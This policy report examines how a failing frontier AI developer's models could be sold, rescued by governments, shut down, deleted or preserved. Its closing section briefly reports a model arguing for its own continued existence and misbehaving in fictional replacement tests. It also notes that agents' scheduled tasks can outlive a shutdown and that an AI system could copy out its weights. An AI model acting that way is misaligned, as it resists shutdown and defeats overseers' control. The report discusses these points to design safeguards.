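An investor's bankruptcy can also affect a developer. FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic before it collapsed in November 2022. Its estate sold the shares in 2024, roughly two-thirds of them in March for $884 million and the rest in June for about $452 million. The largest buyer in March belonged to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi investors on national-security grounds.

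The sale did not affect the safety of Anthropic's models, because the estate owned only non-voting shares and Anthropic kept its weights and staff. But it shows how an estate's need for cash can determine when it sells. In September 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, about ten times the value implied by the estate's sales. FTX's managers could not have foreseen this, and the money helped them repay customers sooner. An estate that held weights would have even more reason to sell early, because a model almost certainly loses value as it ages, whereas shares in a growing company may gain it.

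### Whether public-benefit duties bind a trustee

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. In Chapter 11 their directors can still consider the public interest, but they must also protect the creditors, and a judge reviews their main decisions. Their public-benefit duty might help justify choosing the safer of two similar bids, but it would probably not justify accepting a safer bid that was $500 million lower if the creditors objected.

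Delaware law places the duty to consider the public on directors, and a Chapter 7 trustee is not a director. Generally only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, and they have little reason to do so once their shares are worthless. No court appears to have decided whether a trustee must respect a company's public-benefit purpose, but a trustee who accepted less money to serve that purpose would risk a lawsuit from creditors.

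OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware might carry more weight, because public officials can defend them in court. A trustee could argue that the agreements are ordinary contracts, which the estate may reject. The Bankruptcy Code requires sales of a nonprofit's property to comply with state laws on such transfers, which would give the attorneys general a stronger case if OpenAI's main business were a nonprofit. But it is a public benefit corporation, which would probably count as an ordinary business and so be exempt.

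## Government-led rescue, administration or ownership

A bankruptcy judge can hardly choose a safer buyer who offers creditors $500 million less. A government can pay the difference, or it can take charge of the models itself. Either way, it needs legal authority, money and people who know how to run the safeguards. Congress has not passed a law for handling the failure of an AI developer, so US officials would have to adapt powers meant for banks and military suppliers.

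The options below run from the least control to the most. The speeds are estimates based on banks, carmakers and steelworks.

| Option | Legal basis in the US | Speed | Who runs the models the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan or guarantee | Narrow powers in the Defense Production Act, otherwise a new law | Weeks under existing law, months through Congress | The existing managers and staff |
| Equity stake | No general power; needs money that Congress has approved | Weeks to months | The existing managers, with a new shareholder |
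| Financed sale | Bankruptcy law permits the sale, but Congress must approve the money | One to three months | The developer's staff, then the buyer |
| Temporary administrator | None for AI developers | Days, if the law and the administrator are ready | The same staff under a new boss |
| Publicly owned bridge company | None for AI developers | A weekend for a bank, probably months for an AI developer | Staff who accept jobs at the new company |
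| Nationalisation | A new law and fair compensation | Months | A public agency or its contractor, with whoever stays |

### Loans, shares and financed sales

The simplest rescue is a loan, or a guarantee that the government will repay private lenders if the developer cannot. Either would leave the developer's safeguards unchanged at first. But the Federal Reserve may lend in an emergency only through programmes open to many borrowers, and not to insolvent companies. The Defense Production Act allows loan guarantees for goods essential to national defence. But outside a declared emergency, the president must first determine that repayment is reasonably assured, and a company about to miss its payroll would struggle to provide that assurance.

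Congress can also pass its own rescue. In 1971 it guaranteed $250 million of loans to the aircraft maker Lockheed, but the Senate approved the bill by a single vote.

Guarantees affect how companies behave long before they fail. Suppose a developer can sign a computing contract with even odds of earning $10 billion if demand keeps growing or losing $20 billion if it does not. The contract loses $5 billion on average, so a careful board would refuse it. If the board expects the government to cover $15 billion of any loss, the company gains $2.5 billion on average by signing. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2023), a review of government rescues by the UK's public spending watchdog, also warns that existing lenders and shareholders may benefit from public money without contributing any of their own. A rescue loan should therefore be repaid before older debts and cover only safe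 operation, which costs the imaginary developer $32.5 million a month.

Buying shares gives the government part of any recovery and some influence over the board. In August 2025 the US took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely by converting grants that Congress had already approved. President Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading AI labs in June 2026, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* If a developer had no such grants to convert, the government would have to put in new money, which would help creditors first. If the business is worth $12 billion and owes $20 billion, the first $8 billion from taxpayers only covers the creditors' shortfall.

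A shareholding also creates a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department negotiated the Intel deal and employs the government's AI testers. If they found a serious flaw in a partly state-owned model, they would lower the value of the government's shares.

A financed sale may cost far less. In the hypothetical auction, the government could raise the safer bid to match the higher one for $500 million, or for $132.5 million if the developer had set aside its own reserve. In the largest US precedent, the Treasury funded a new company in 2009 that bought General Motors' viable business out of bankruptcy in about 40 days. Taxpayers put in roughly $50 billion and lost about $11 billion. The money came from a financial-crisis law whose spending powers have since expired, so officials would have to ask Congress again.

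### Administrators, bridge companies and nationalisation

An administrator replaces a failing developer's managers but keeps its engineers. US bankruptcy law already has a similar arrangement for railways, in which a trustee takes over the bankrupt company. The trustee is chosen from a list of five candidates supplied by the Secretary of Transportation. On major questions, the trustee and the court must consider the public interest as well as the creditors' interests. Congress could write the same rule for frontier developers in a few pages, but it would be harder to find five candidates who understand model security.

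A bridge company takes over the useful parts of a failed business until a buyer appears. The FDIC seized Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, had a bridge bank open on Monday, and sold most of it two weeks later. It offered the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their normal pay. No agency has the powers, money or staff to do this for an AI developer. A bridge can also last much longer than planned. Conrail, which Congress created to run bankrupt railways, opened in 1976 and remained government-owned until 1987.

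Nationalisation needs the clearest legal authority. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without Congress's approval, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. A federal statute lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission if it pays for them, but the statute does not mention trade secrets, the most likely legal protection for model weights.

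The government could avoid these disputes by bidding for the assets in bankruptcy like any other buyer. The UK did this in 2020, when it and an Indian partner bought the satellite operator OneWeb out of US bankruptcy for $1 billion. The National Audit Office notes that the senior official responsible asked the minister for a formal order before going ahead. Officials do this when they have serious concerns about a decision, such as whether it is good value for money.

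### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, when the US needed steel and ships for the Korean War. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use it to change Anthropic's terms of service, as Hallard recounts, and then designated the company a supply chain risk.

The Act lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders, though the government still pays. An order for access to a model the developer already sells would fit these powers fairly well, but an order for the weights would not. Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years, unless the department directs otherwise. An order for a new version of a model with its refusals removed would be even more doubtful. Hallard notes that lawyers are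 unsure whether the government can compel a company to make a new product, even one as simple as a mask.

The government can also use the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose information. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report safety tests and large computing clusters. A similar order could require a developer in distress to report how many copies of its weights exist and how many weeks of cash it has left.

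The Defense Production Act's power to compel contracts expressly excludes employment contracts, so the president could force a developer to serve the government first but could not stop its security engineers from resigning. The government also cannot use the Act to seize a company, because Congress let the original 1950 law's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

In an insolvency, the most useful order might be one requiring the cloud provider to put the failed developer's storage, logs and monitoring ahead of other customers' work. Cloud companies already sell these services, and the Act protects a company from damages for obeying an order. Officials would have to show a national-defence need and pay for the services. Another part of the Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. Rivals could use such an agreement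 to lend engineers to the failed developer, but officials should prepare it in advance because approval is slow.

### Powers to stop a model

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary vetting of advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Labs can give the government access to a model before release, but they do not need a licence.

Later that month the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 anyway. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, but that the officials had given no specifics. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic maintained the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review concludes that labs, cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision, and that nobody has established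 who had the authority to make it. Many details remain classified or disputed, so this account deserves some caution.

The episode suggests that officials can get a model taken out of public use without owning the company or passing a law. That would help if a failing developer could no longer monitor its service. But a restriction does not protect the weights, and it cuts off revenue. If the lost revenue raised the imaginary developer's cash use from $1 billion to $2 billion a month, it would halve the time left to find a buyer.

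The proposed FRONTIER Act would supply some of the missing authority. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Developers of frontier models would have to plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)

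This power is poorly suited to insolvency. A developer without money has probably stopped training already, and the danger comes from models it has finished. If its safety team had funding for only six more weeks, lawyers could dispute whether the risk was imminent. A suspension also needs funding, because the developer would lose revenue while still having to secure its model weights.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain ways of shutting down advanced systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would have little effect if the only engineer able to carry it out had left the company.

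Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible vote on a combined bill in December. Senators were discussing a different approach, in which the government would go to federal court to block an unsafe model and the company could contest the decision. But Trump has said that existing powers are adequate, which suggests that he might not sign either, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)

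Trahan's office says the House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. This could even remove a protection, because the *Midlantic* decision stops trustees from abandoning dangerous property in violation of state law. Without California's SB 53, a court might have less reason to stop a trustee from abandoning weights, unless Congress put an equivalent duty into the federal law.

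### Bulb and special administration

UK law provides for special administration in several industries, including water, rail and energy, but not for AI developers. In this procedure, a court appoints an administrator whose first duty is to keep a vital service running, ahead of paying creditors.

The energy supplier Bulb, which had 1.5 million customers, entered special administration in November 2021 after wholesale prices jumped and a price cap stopped suppliers from passing on the cost. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023), the regulator, Ofgem, learned in late summer that Bulb was in serious trouble. Bulb gave notice on 20 November, and four days later the High Court appointed three administrators from the advisory firm Teneo. Officials could act this quickly because they had rehearsed a large supplier's failure between 2018 and 2020 and kept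 template court papers and a funding agreement ready.

Most of Bulb's staff stayed, and the auditors found no sign that any customer had lost supply, but the government's oversight board later worried that resignations might disrupt the service. A frontier developer's engineers would have far better job offers than Bulb's staff did.

Finding a buyer was the slowest part of the process. Advisers approached 77 companies and investors, but only one, the rival supplier Octopus, made a final bid. Bulb spent 13 months in administration before its customers moved to Octopus. By January 2023 the estimated cost to taxpayers, before repayments, was £3.02 billion, about £2,000 per customer. Teneo expected fees for itself, its lawyers and its sale advisers to reach about £60 million, according to The Independent's *Bulb administration to cost £60m, MPs told*.

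Most of the £3.02 billion was in effect a loan. Falling energy prices greatly reduced the expected bill, the BBC's *Octopus to repay £3bn to taxpayers for Bulb rescue* reported in 2024. Octopus made its last payment that September. NotLtd's *UK Government nets £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter* says the public finances suffered no loss and puts the government's profit at £1.5 billion.

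Luck contributed to this result. The energy ministry, backed by the Treasury, told Teneo to buy most of Bulb's energy only a day ahead, although Ofgem had advised fixing the price of at least some of it earlier. Prices then fell, and Teneo estimated that the decision saved £240.7 million, but a rise would have cost taxpayers heavily. Officials funding an AI rescue could similarly overrule specialists, for example by keeping a profitable service open after the safety team has asked to close it.

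An AI rescue would also be less likely to pay for itself than the rescue of an energy company, because models become outdated while households keep needing gas and electricity. If a $12 billion AI business lost half its value every year, it would be worth about $5.7 billion after 13 months.

### Speciality Steel UK and liquidation with state money

Companies that fall outside the special procedures go through ordinary insolvency, and the government can pay to keep them open. Speciality Steel UK makes steel for aircraft landing gear and munitions, and employs about 1,300 people. A judge put it into compulsory liquidation in August 2025. The Official Receiver, a civil servant who acts as liquidator, took control, with Teneo as special managers. By April 2026 the government had committed £50 million to keep its sites open (Austen, 2026, *Preferred bidder for former Liberty steelworks in Rotherham*).

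That month the Official Receiver gave one bidder about five weeks of exclusive talks (Insolvency Service, *Speciality Steel UK Limited*). Five months later ministers rejected the bid and said they would work towards buying the company (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Government moves to acquire Speciality Steel UK*, 2026). The business secretary expected the purchase to take another four to six months and cost around £350 million, including paying off creditors.

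The bidder, reportedly the Norwegian firm Blastr Green Steel, objected that its offer was fully funded, would cost taxpayers nothing and could be completed within 12 weeks, according to LBC's *Government to take over Speciality Steel UK*. The minister said he had serious concerns about its financing. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, but the dispute shows how a government that pays for a liquidation can end up accepting no buyer but itself.

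Liquidation kept the sites safe and the staff paid, but production stopped for months and many workers were furloughed on reduced wages. A furloughed response team cannot monitor a running AI service, and engineers with other offers would not wait a year for a decision. State-funded liquidation would be much better suited to weights that the government keeps offline than to a service with millions of users.

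### What an AI version would need

In the 2026 paper *A Critical Review of UK Special Administrations and Their Alternatives*, the legal scholars Parry, Vaccari and Chapagain count 21 special procedures outside finance, with different triggers, funding and protections for administrators. Some have never been used, and digital infrastructure is left out without good reason. UKCloud, which held secure data for several government departments, went into liquidation in 2022.

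Large failures such as Speciality Steel end in liquidation because private administrators do not want the risk of uncertain safety and environmental liabilities, so the Official Receiver has to step in. An administrator of a frontier model would face even greater risk, because a misused model could cause harm that no insurer would cover.

Parry and colleagues propose a single procedure for any provider whose failure would seriously threaten public welfare. The government would fund it automatically, and the administrator would be protected from legal claims. A general procedure would suit AI well, because Parliament is unlikely to write a special law for a kind of company that has not failed yet. Automatic funding is harder to defend, since lenders who expect public money may lend more carelessly. Parry and colleagues argue that special administration is not a bailout because the state recovers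 its money before other creditors, but that protects taxpayers only while the company is worth more than the state has spent on it.

An AI version would need at least the following:

- A trigger that comes before the cash runs out, such as a reserve falling below its minimum or only three people remaining qualified for a critical task.
- A first duty to secure the weights and keep the safeguards working, with creditors second.
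- An administrator chosen in advance, with engineers who already have security clearance.
- Public funding that creditors repay from the sale, and protection from lawsuits for the administrator and staff.
- A power to keep cloud contracts running and move them to a new owner. Ministers used such a power to transfer Bulb's customers and supply licence to Octopus.
- A safety reviewer who reports to the court and can object when the administrator or the government wants to loosen a safeguard.

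The UK's preparations for the failure of another energy supplier are a useful example. Officials have a handbook, a preferred administrator with two reserves, an independent panel to check requests for money, and a "break glass pack" for the first 96 hours, according to UK Parliament's *Bulb Energy*. They also rehearse regularly. Much of this existed before Bulb failed, but MPs criticised it for neglecting everything after the start of an administration, including the sale. A similar pack for an AI developer would contain the sealed list of model copies, the names of the key holders and the order in which to close services.

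If an AI administration lasted as long as Bulb's, safe operation would cost $422.5 million at the imaginary developer's rates. Retention pay would bring the total to $497.5 million, $130 million more than the reserve. Keeping the public service open at a net cost of $200 million a month would add $2.6 billion. The government would therefore save the most by closing an unprofitable service early.

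The UK could not do all this alone. A British court could put a US developer's London subsidiary into administration, but it would have little practical power over model weights on servers in the US.

### Whether governments should step in

In late 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for the company. Officials soon said they were not considering one, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

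David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, said that the US had several frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. The argument is strong where customers are concerned, because they can quickly move to a rival's model. Chips can also run other companies' software, and engineers can join companies that managed their money better. A rescue would penalise those companies by keeping a weaker competitor in business.

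In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Anton Leicht accepts part of this. Much of the money in AI is committed to data centres and chips that do not exist yet, and other users could absorb many of the existing ones. But he doubts that the government could let OpenAI fail and keep the rest of the industry healthy, because share prices, suppliers and foreign governments all depend on the company, and the public identifies it with AI in general.

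Leicht thinks OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from a bailout, because the impression reassures investors and discourages politicians from withdrawing support. He considers a bailout unlikely. The US government rescued Lockheed for its military value and the carmakers for their jobs, but OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California. A crash would also undermine the strategic argument for a bailout, since voters, most of whom already dislike the industry, would ask why such an important technology had missed its revenue targets.

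The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power, opposes any rescue. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the bailout has already begun, and lists tax credits, direct investments, help with foreign sales and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. The best argument for its position is fairness, because investors took the risk in return for the profits. Each new subsidy also makes the next one harder to refuse. But the institute defines a bailout very broadly, and a loan to a power station does not show that the government would pay a developer's debts.

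The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders reach the opposite conclusion in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, arguing that a company can be worthless to shareholders and still valuable to the public. Rival models are much alike and become outdated within months, which keeps profits low, but many people would miss them. Schneier and Sanders would turn the research side into something like the national laboratories and run the computing as a regulated utility. Public owners could avoid advertising, use properly licensed data and avoid paying to train similar models at several companies. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, though none has had to absorb a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic.

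Sacks and AI Now give good reasons for letting shareholders and lenders lose their money, but neither says who should guard the weights afterwards. A government can refuse to save the company and still pay people to guard the weights. This would cost $32.5 million a month, a small public expense. It also gives investors little reason to take more risks, because none of the money goes to them. Schneier and Sanders argue for a public research service, which is a much larger commitment and needs a separate decision.

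### Whether the staff would work for the state

Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with civil service pay and let those who object leave. Hallard predicts that many would leave, and that government control would destroy much of what the government wanted.

In Hallard's scenario, officials force a lab to remove a model's refusals. The staff comply, but they work less hard and write more documents to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long. Investors then become alarmed, and the government rescues the lab by guaranteeing its computing contracts, a stage Hallard calls the "bailout trap". In return, the government demands board seats, reports and secret work. Security clearances divide the teams, and customers gradually leave. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

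Hallard worries about losing the lead over other labs, while Schneier and Sanders would gladly give up the race. The narrower question for safety is whether the 150 or so people who guard and monitor the models would stay for a year or two.

Pay at the top of the ordinary US civil service is about $200,000 a year. The imaginary developer budgets $1 million for each safety-critical employee, so moving them to civil service pay would save at most $120 million a year. If the pay cut raised each person's chance of leaving from 20% to 80%, a task that needs two of its five qualified people would have a 74% chance of stopping, up from 0.7%. The saving would not justify the pay cut if it put a model worth billions of dollars at risk.

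The UK AI Security Institute has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind even though it pays much less than the labs do. But those researchers chose the job rather than having a new employer imposed on them. Some of Hallard's alignment researchers might prefer a public custodian to a commercial buyer, provided the custodian did not ask them to remove safeguards.

Anthropic could provide better evidence by comparing resignations among its safety staff before and after the February dispute and the June restriction with those at other labs over the same months. A clear rise would support Hallard, although Anthropic's growing value gave people a strong reason to stay. Public institutes could publish how many candidates from frontier labs accept their offers and how long they remain. The most direct test would be to now offer safety-critical staff reserve contracts that take effect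 only if the developer fails, at civil-service pay for some and market pay for others. A government would learn far more from how many signed than from an opinion poll.

Until such evidence exists, a government should plan to pay close to market rates for a limited period. It could do this by employing staff through contractors, as most of the national laboratories that Schneier and Sanders admire do. Contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories, so most of the scientists are not civil servants and do not have to accept civil-service pay.

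### The risks of each option

| Option | Staff | Independent safety judgement | Public money | Misuse by the state | Incentive to take risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan or guarantee | Mostly stay while they trust the company | Little change, unless the lender adds conditions | Large if the company fails anyway | Low | High, because investors are protected |
| Equity stake | Mostly stay, if their shares keep some value | Weaker, because the state tests a company it partly owns | The whole stake | Moderate | High if old shareholders keep their shares |
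| Financed sale | Depend on the buyer | Depends on the contract | Limited to the subsidy | Low | Low if shareholders lose everything |
| Administrator | Need retention pay | Strong only if the administrator can refuse ministers | Grows with every month of delay | Moderate | Low if the state is repaid first |
| Bridge company | Must accept a new employer | Ministers may interfere | Large if no buyer appears | High | Low |
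| Nationalisation | Many may leave | No outside owner can refuse the state | Open-ended | Highest | Low for shareholders, higher for lenders who expect full payment |

Rescue plans usually give too little attention to misuse by the state. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War was over the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In June 2026 there were reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A private developer can at least refuse a request and argue its case in public, whereas a government that owned the weights could remove the model's refusals itself, possibly without its citizens ever finding out.

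A law that creates an administrator or a public owner should therefore limit what either may do with the models. It could allow only storage, monitoring, testing and running the existing service, and require a court's approval for any further training or new military use. Every copy that leaves storage should appear in a log that an outside inspector can read. The inspector should report to Congress and the court, because an official whom the president can dismiss would find it hard to object. These powers should expire after, say, 18 months unless Congress renews them, so that a temporary custodian can't keep a frontier model indefinitely by failing to find a buyer.

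## Closing down: deleting, keeping or handing over the models

If no buyer or government takes the models, the developer or its trustee has to close the service and decide what happens to the weights. This takes months and requires money and some of the safety-critical staff.

No frontier developer has shut down and had to decide what to do with its models. Character.AI prepared to shut down, telling users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down unless somebody made a workable bid. It then found a buyer and said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the platform would keep operating. The evidence on closure therefore comes mostly from healthy companies that retired single models.

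### Closing the service in order

The developer should start by warning customers and suggesting substitutes, because many will be slow to move. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied thousands of code changes in which software projects replaced models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had withdrawn. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date. Nearly half of these late changes were planned updates with no sign that anything had broken, so the figure overstates the damage.

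Longer notice seems to help. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes were late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice that it was closing its Assistants API, a tool for building AI assistants. Customers had to rewrite code to leave that tool, which may also have led them to plan ahead.

A failing developer can hardly afford a year of notice. If the imaginary developer's public service loses $200 million a month, a year's notice costs $2.4 billion, and even 60 days costs more than the $367.5 million reserve. It could reduce the loss by closing free accounts first and keeping the service open only to paying customers for the rest of the notice period. Those customers also face a harder move than most of the projects in Kim's study, because they all have to switch providers when the service closes, and only about 8% of the projects switched.

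Some customers won't notice that their software has stopped working. Kim found one program for identifying breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared. The developer can find such customers by switching the model off for an hour on announced dates, as GitHub did in 2020 before it ended password logins for its API. It should also include a warning in the replies sent to customers' software, because emails may go to a contractor who left long ago.

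People who use a chatbot for companionship need a different kind of notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites a study of the closure of Soulmate AI, a companion app, which found that some users saw the loss as a technical matter and others as a death. Character.AI's notice linked to support resources and to tools for exporting or deleting chats.

Next the developer stops its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, and revokes the credentials that let them into other systems. Switching off an agent may not stop its work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the agent may already have scheduled a task or delegated one to another agent. If a program is set to start a new task when the agent's regular signal stops, engineers have to disable that program before switching off the agent. They can't undo what an agent has already done outside the company,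 such as sending a file.

Standards for retiring AI agents and revoking their access are still immature. NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends removing a retired agent from every list of permissions, so that no unused access remains. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends marking the agent as retired and keeping its records for later audits, which a developer can do as well as removing its permissions.

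Only the customer can withdraw access that it gave an agent directly, such as access to its email, so the closure notice should ask customers to do this by a fixed date. A login attempt by a retired agent would show that somebody had failed to revoke a credential.

The developer should also limit what its own models can do during the closure. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence in fictional tests where it faced replacement, and misbehaved when it had no other option. These were not real shutdowns, but a model that helps staff search for copies of the weights should not be able to move or delete them.

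The developer then ends access to the models, including through cloud platforms that resell them. It can do this very quickly. Jordaan reports in *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI* that customers worldwide lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, the day Anthropic received the government's order. A developer should cut access this quickly only when it can no longer monitor the model. The most likely mistake is to leave one route open, such as a contractor platform. An outside firm can try every known route to check that it is closed, and an unexpectedly high computing bill would suggest that somebody is still using the model.

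After closing the service, the developer decides separately whether to delete, keep or hand over each set of weights, because an old chatbot and an unreleased model with hacking skills need different treatment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating unsafe material and recording its origins before deleting it, so that deletion does not destroy evidence of an incident. If engineers find more or fewer copies than the company's list shows, they should stop and find out why.

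The records go to a keeper outside the company, and the last staff leave after someone has checked that the keeper can open the records. A trustee trying to save money might dismiss the last engineer on the day the service closes, and later learn from a cloud provider's unanswered emails that old backups still exist. Keeping two engineers for another six months would cost about $1 million at the imaginary developer's rates.

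### Four ends for the weights

| End | Case for | Case against | Creditors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nobody can steal or misuse a model that no longer exists | Researchers and courts lose it for good | Nothing |
| Sealed storage with a third party | Keeps research, evidence and a later sale possible | Thieves may reach it, or the custodian may fail | Perhaps the price of a later sale |
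| Handover to a government institute | Staff who have tested the model can study it | The state may use it for surveillance or weapons | Whatever the government pays |
| Public release | Researchers and former users keep access | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall it | Nothing, unless donors pay |

Deletion makes most sense for an unreleased model that has dangerous abilities and unfinished protections. But people suing the developer may need the model to show how it behaved, and federal law makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct an investigation or a bankruptcy case. Creditors may also object, because although weights that nobody bought probably have little value, a lender can argue that a buyer might appear later. The company should therefore ask for the lenders' consent or a court order before deleting anything.

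Sealed storage avoids these disputes by postponing the decision. The custodian keeps the encrypted weights offline, and the key can be split among three organisations so that any two, but no single one, can decrypt them. The custodian also has to keep the model's architecture and the code that runs it, because the weights are of little use without them.

*Proof of retention* estimates that storing a large model would cost a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over 30 years with backup copies. Guards, inspections and insurance would cost far more. If they came to $2 million a year (an invented figure), 20 years would require a fund of about $33 million earning 2% after inflation, roughly what the imaginary developer spends on one month of safe operation.

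The main danger of keeping a model is theft. If thieves have a 0.5% chance of succeeding each year, the risk is about 2.5% over five years and 9.5% over 20. Outsiders would also struggle to check the custodian's security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors may find it easy to confirm that a data centre can prevent chip theft, but harder to confirm the much higher security that weights need. A fixed end date for storage would limit the risk. By then, newer models may have made the old one harmless enough to release, and if not, the custodian could delete it.

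A government institute could offer better security than a private custodian, and some institutes already employ people who have tested frontier models. But the institute might come under pressure to pass the weights to an intelligence agency or the armed forces. A private custodian could instead hold the weights and let the institute run tests at its site without receiving a copy. Research could then continue, and the custodian could still refuse the state's other requests.

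Public release keeps a model available without anyone having to pay for guards or a custodian. When the company behind the 3D graphics program Blender closed in 2002, supporters raised €100,000 to buy the code from its investors and publish it. Donors could similarly pay a failed developer's creditors to release an old model.

Releasing the weights of a frontier model carries much greater risks. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes ways to restrict a dangerous model after its release, but notes that most cannot be enforced once the weights are public. The model may also reproduce personal information from its training data. Release is reasonable if freely available models can already do everything the developer's model can, but is otherwise reckless.

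For most recent models, sealed storage with an end date is probably the best choice, provided the money and a competent custodian are in place before the company closes. Otherwise, deleting a dangerous model is safer than leaving it on an unguarded server.

### How deletion works and why it is hard to prove

To delete a model, engineers first stop every program that might create a new copy. They then record a digital fingerprint of the model file, remove the file from storage and working machines, and destroy the encryption keys. Destroying the keys is the most useful step because it makes every copy encrypted with them unreadable, including forgotten backups. It does not affect unencrypted copies or copies encrypted with a different key. Engineers also have to shut down any machines running the model, because their chips hold readable weights in memory.

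Cloud storage makes deletion slower. Providers keep deleted files for a while in case a customer deleted them by mistake, and backups can last longer. Google tells its cloud customers that complete deletion can take about six months. A trustee with enough money for 90 days could therefore close the company before the last copy is deleted.

Proving that a company still has a model's weights is much easier than proving that it has deleted every copy. *Proof of retention* describes a method for proving possession. The company registers a fingerprint of the weights, then regularly publishes a short mathematical proof that it still has a matching file. The proof reveals nothing about the file's contents. An auditor has to confirm at the start that the file is the real model, since the company could otherwise register a file full of zeros.

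No such proof can show that every copy has gone. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) similarly notes that removing training data from one store does not show that it has gone from backups, caches, saved versions of the model or other copies.

Regulators have relied on the company's word that it has deleted its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo-app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos, and to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A sworn statement discourages lying, but it does not help an honest company find a copy it has forgotten. An outside examiner should also compare the company's list with storage records, watch staff destroy the keys, and search again after the cloud provider's deletion period ends.

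Copies held by partners, such as Microsoft's copies of OpenAI's models, are the largest gap. A cloud company that resells a model may have its own copies and keys, and a commercial reason to keep them. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers in 2023 to deal carefully with partners that have access to weights. A developer could require each partner to delete its copies when the developer closes, and to let an examiner check. It has to negotiate these terms while it is healthy, because a partner has little reason to give up a valuable licence once the developer is about to close.

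### What happens to Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released, and of every future model it used heavily inside the company, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving old models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Models that expect to be preserved may have less reason to resist replacement. Most speculatively, a model might have interests that deletion would harm.

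Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company interviewed the model about its retirement and kept it available to paying users. Anthropic has not promised to keep every model available, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it runs.

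Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts most of these reasons but argues that the promise could be dangerous. Tests before release can miss a model's abilities, so Anthropic might discover months later that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that situation, and that it should not have made the promise if such a situation is plausible.

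A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping such a model offline under maximum security for a limited time, so that researchers could learn why it was dangerous. This answers much of the objection for a rich company, but it works less well for a failing one because security weakens as staff leave.

*Model weight preservation* describes Haggstrom's concern as fairly compelling, and argues that a promise with safety exceptions is more believable than an absolute one. It also questions whether storing weights would help a model that had interests, since keeping a person's DNA does not let them survive death and keeping a model's weights may be no different. If so, the welfare argument for keeping a dangerous model is weak, although the arguments from research and evidence remain.

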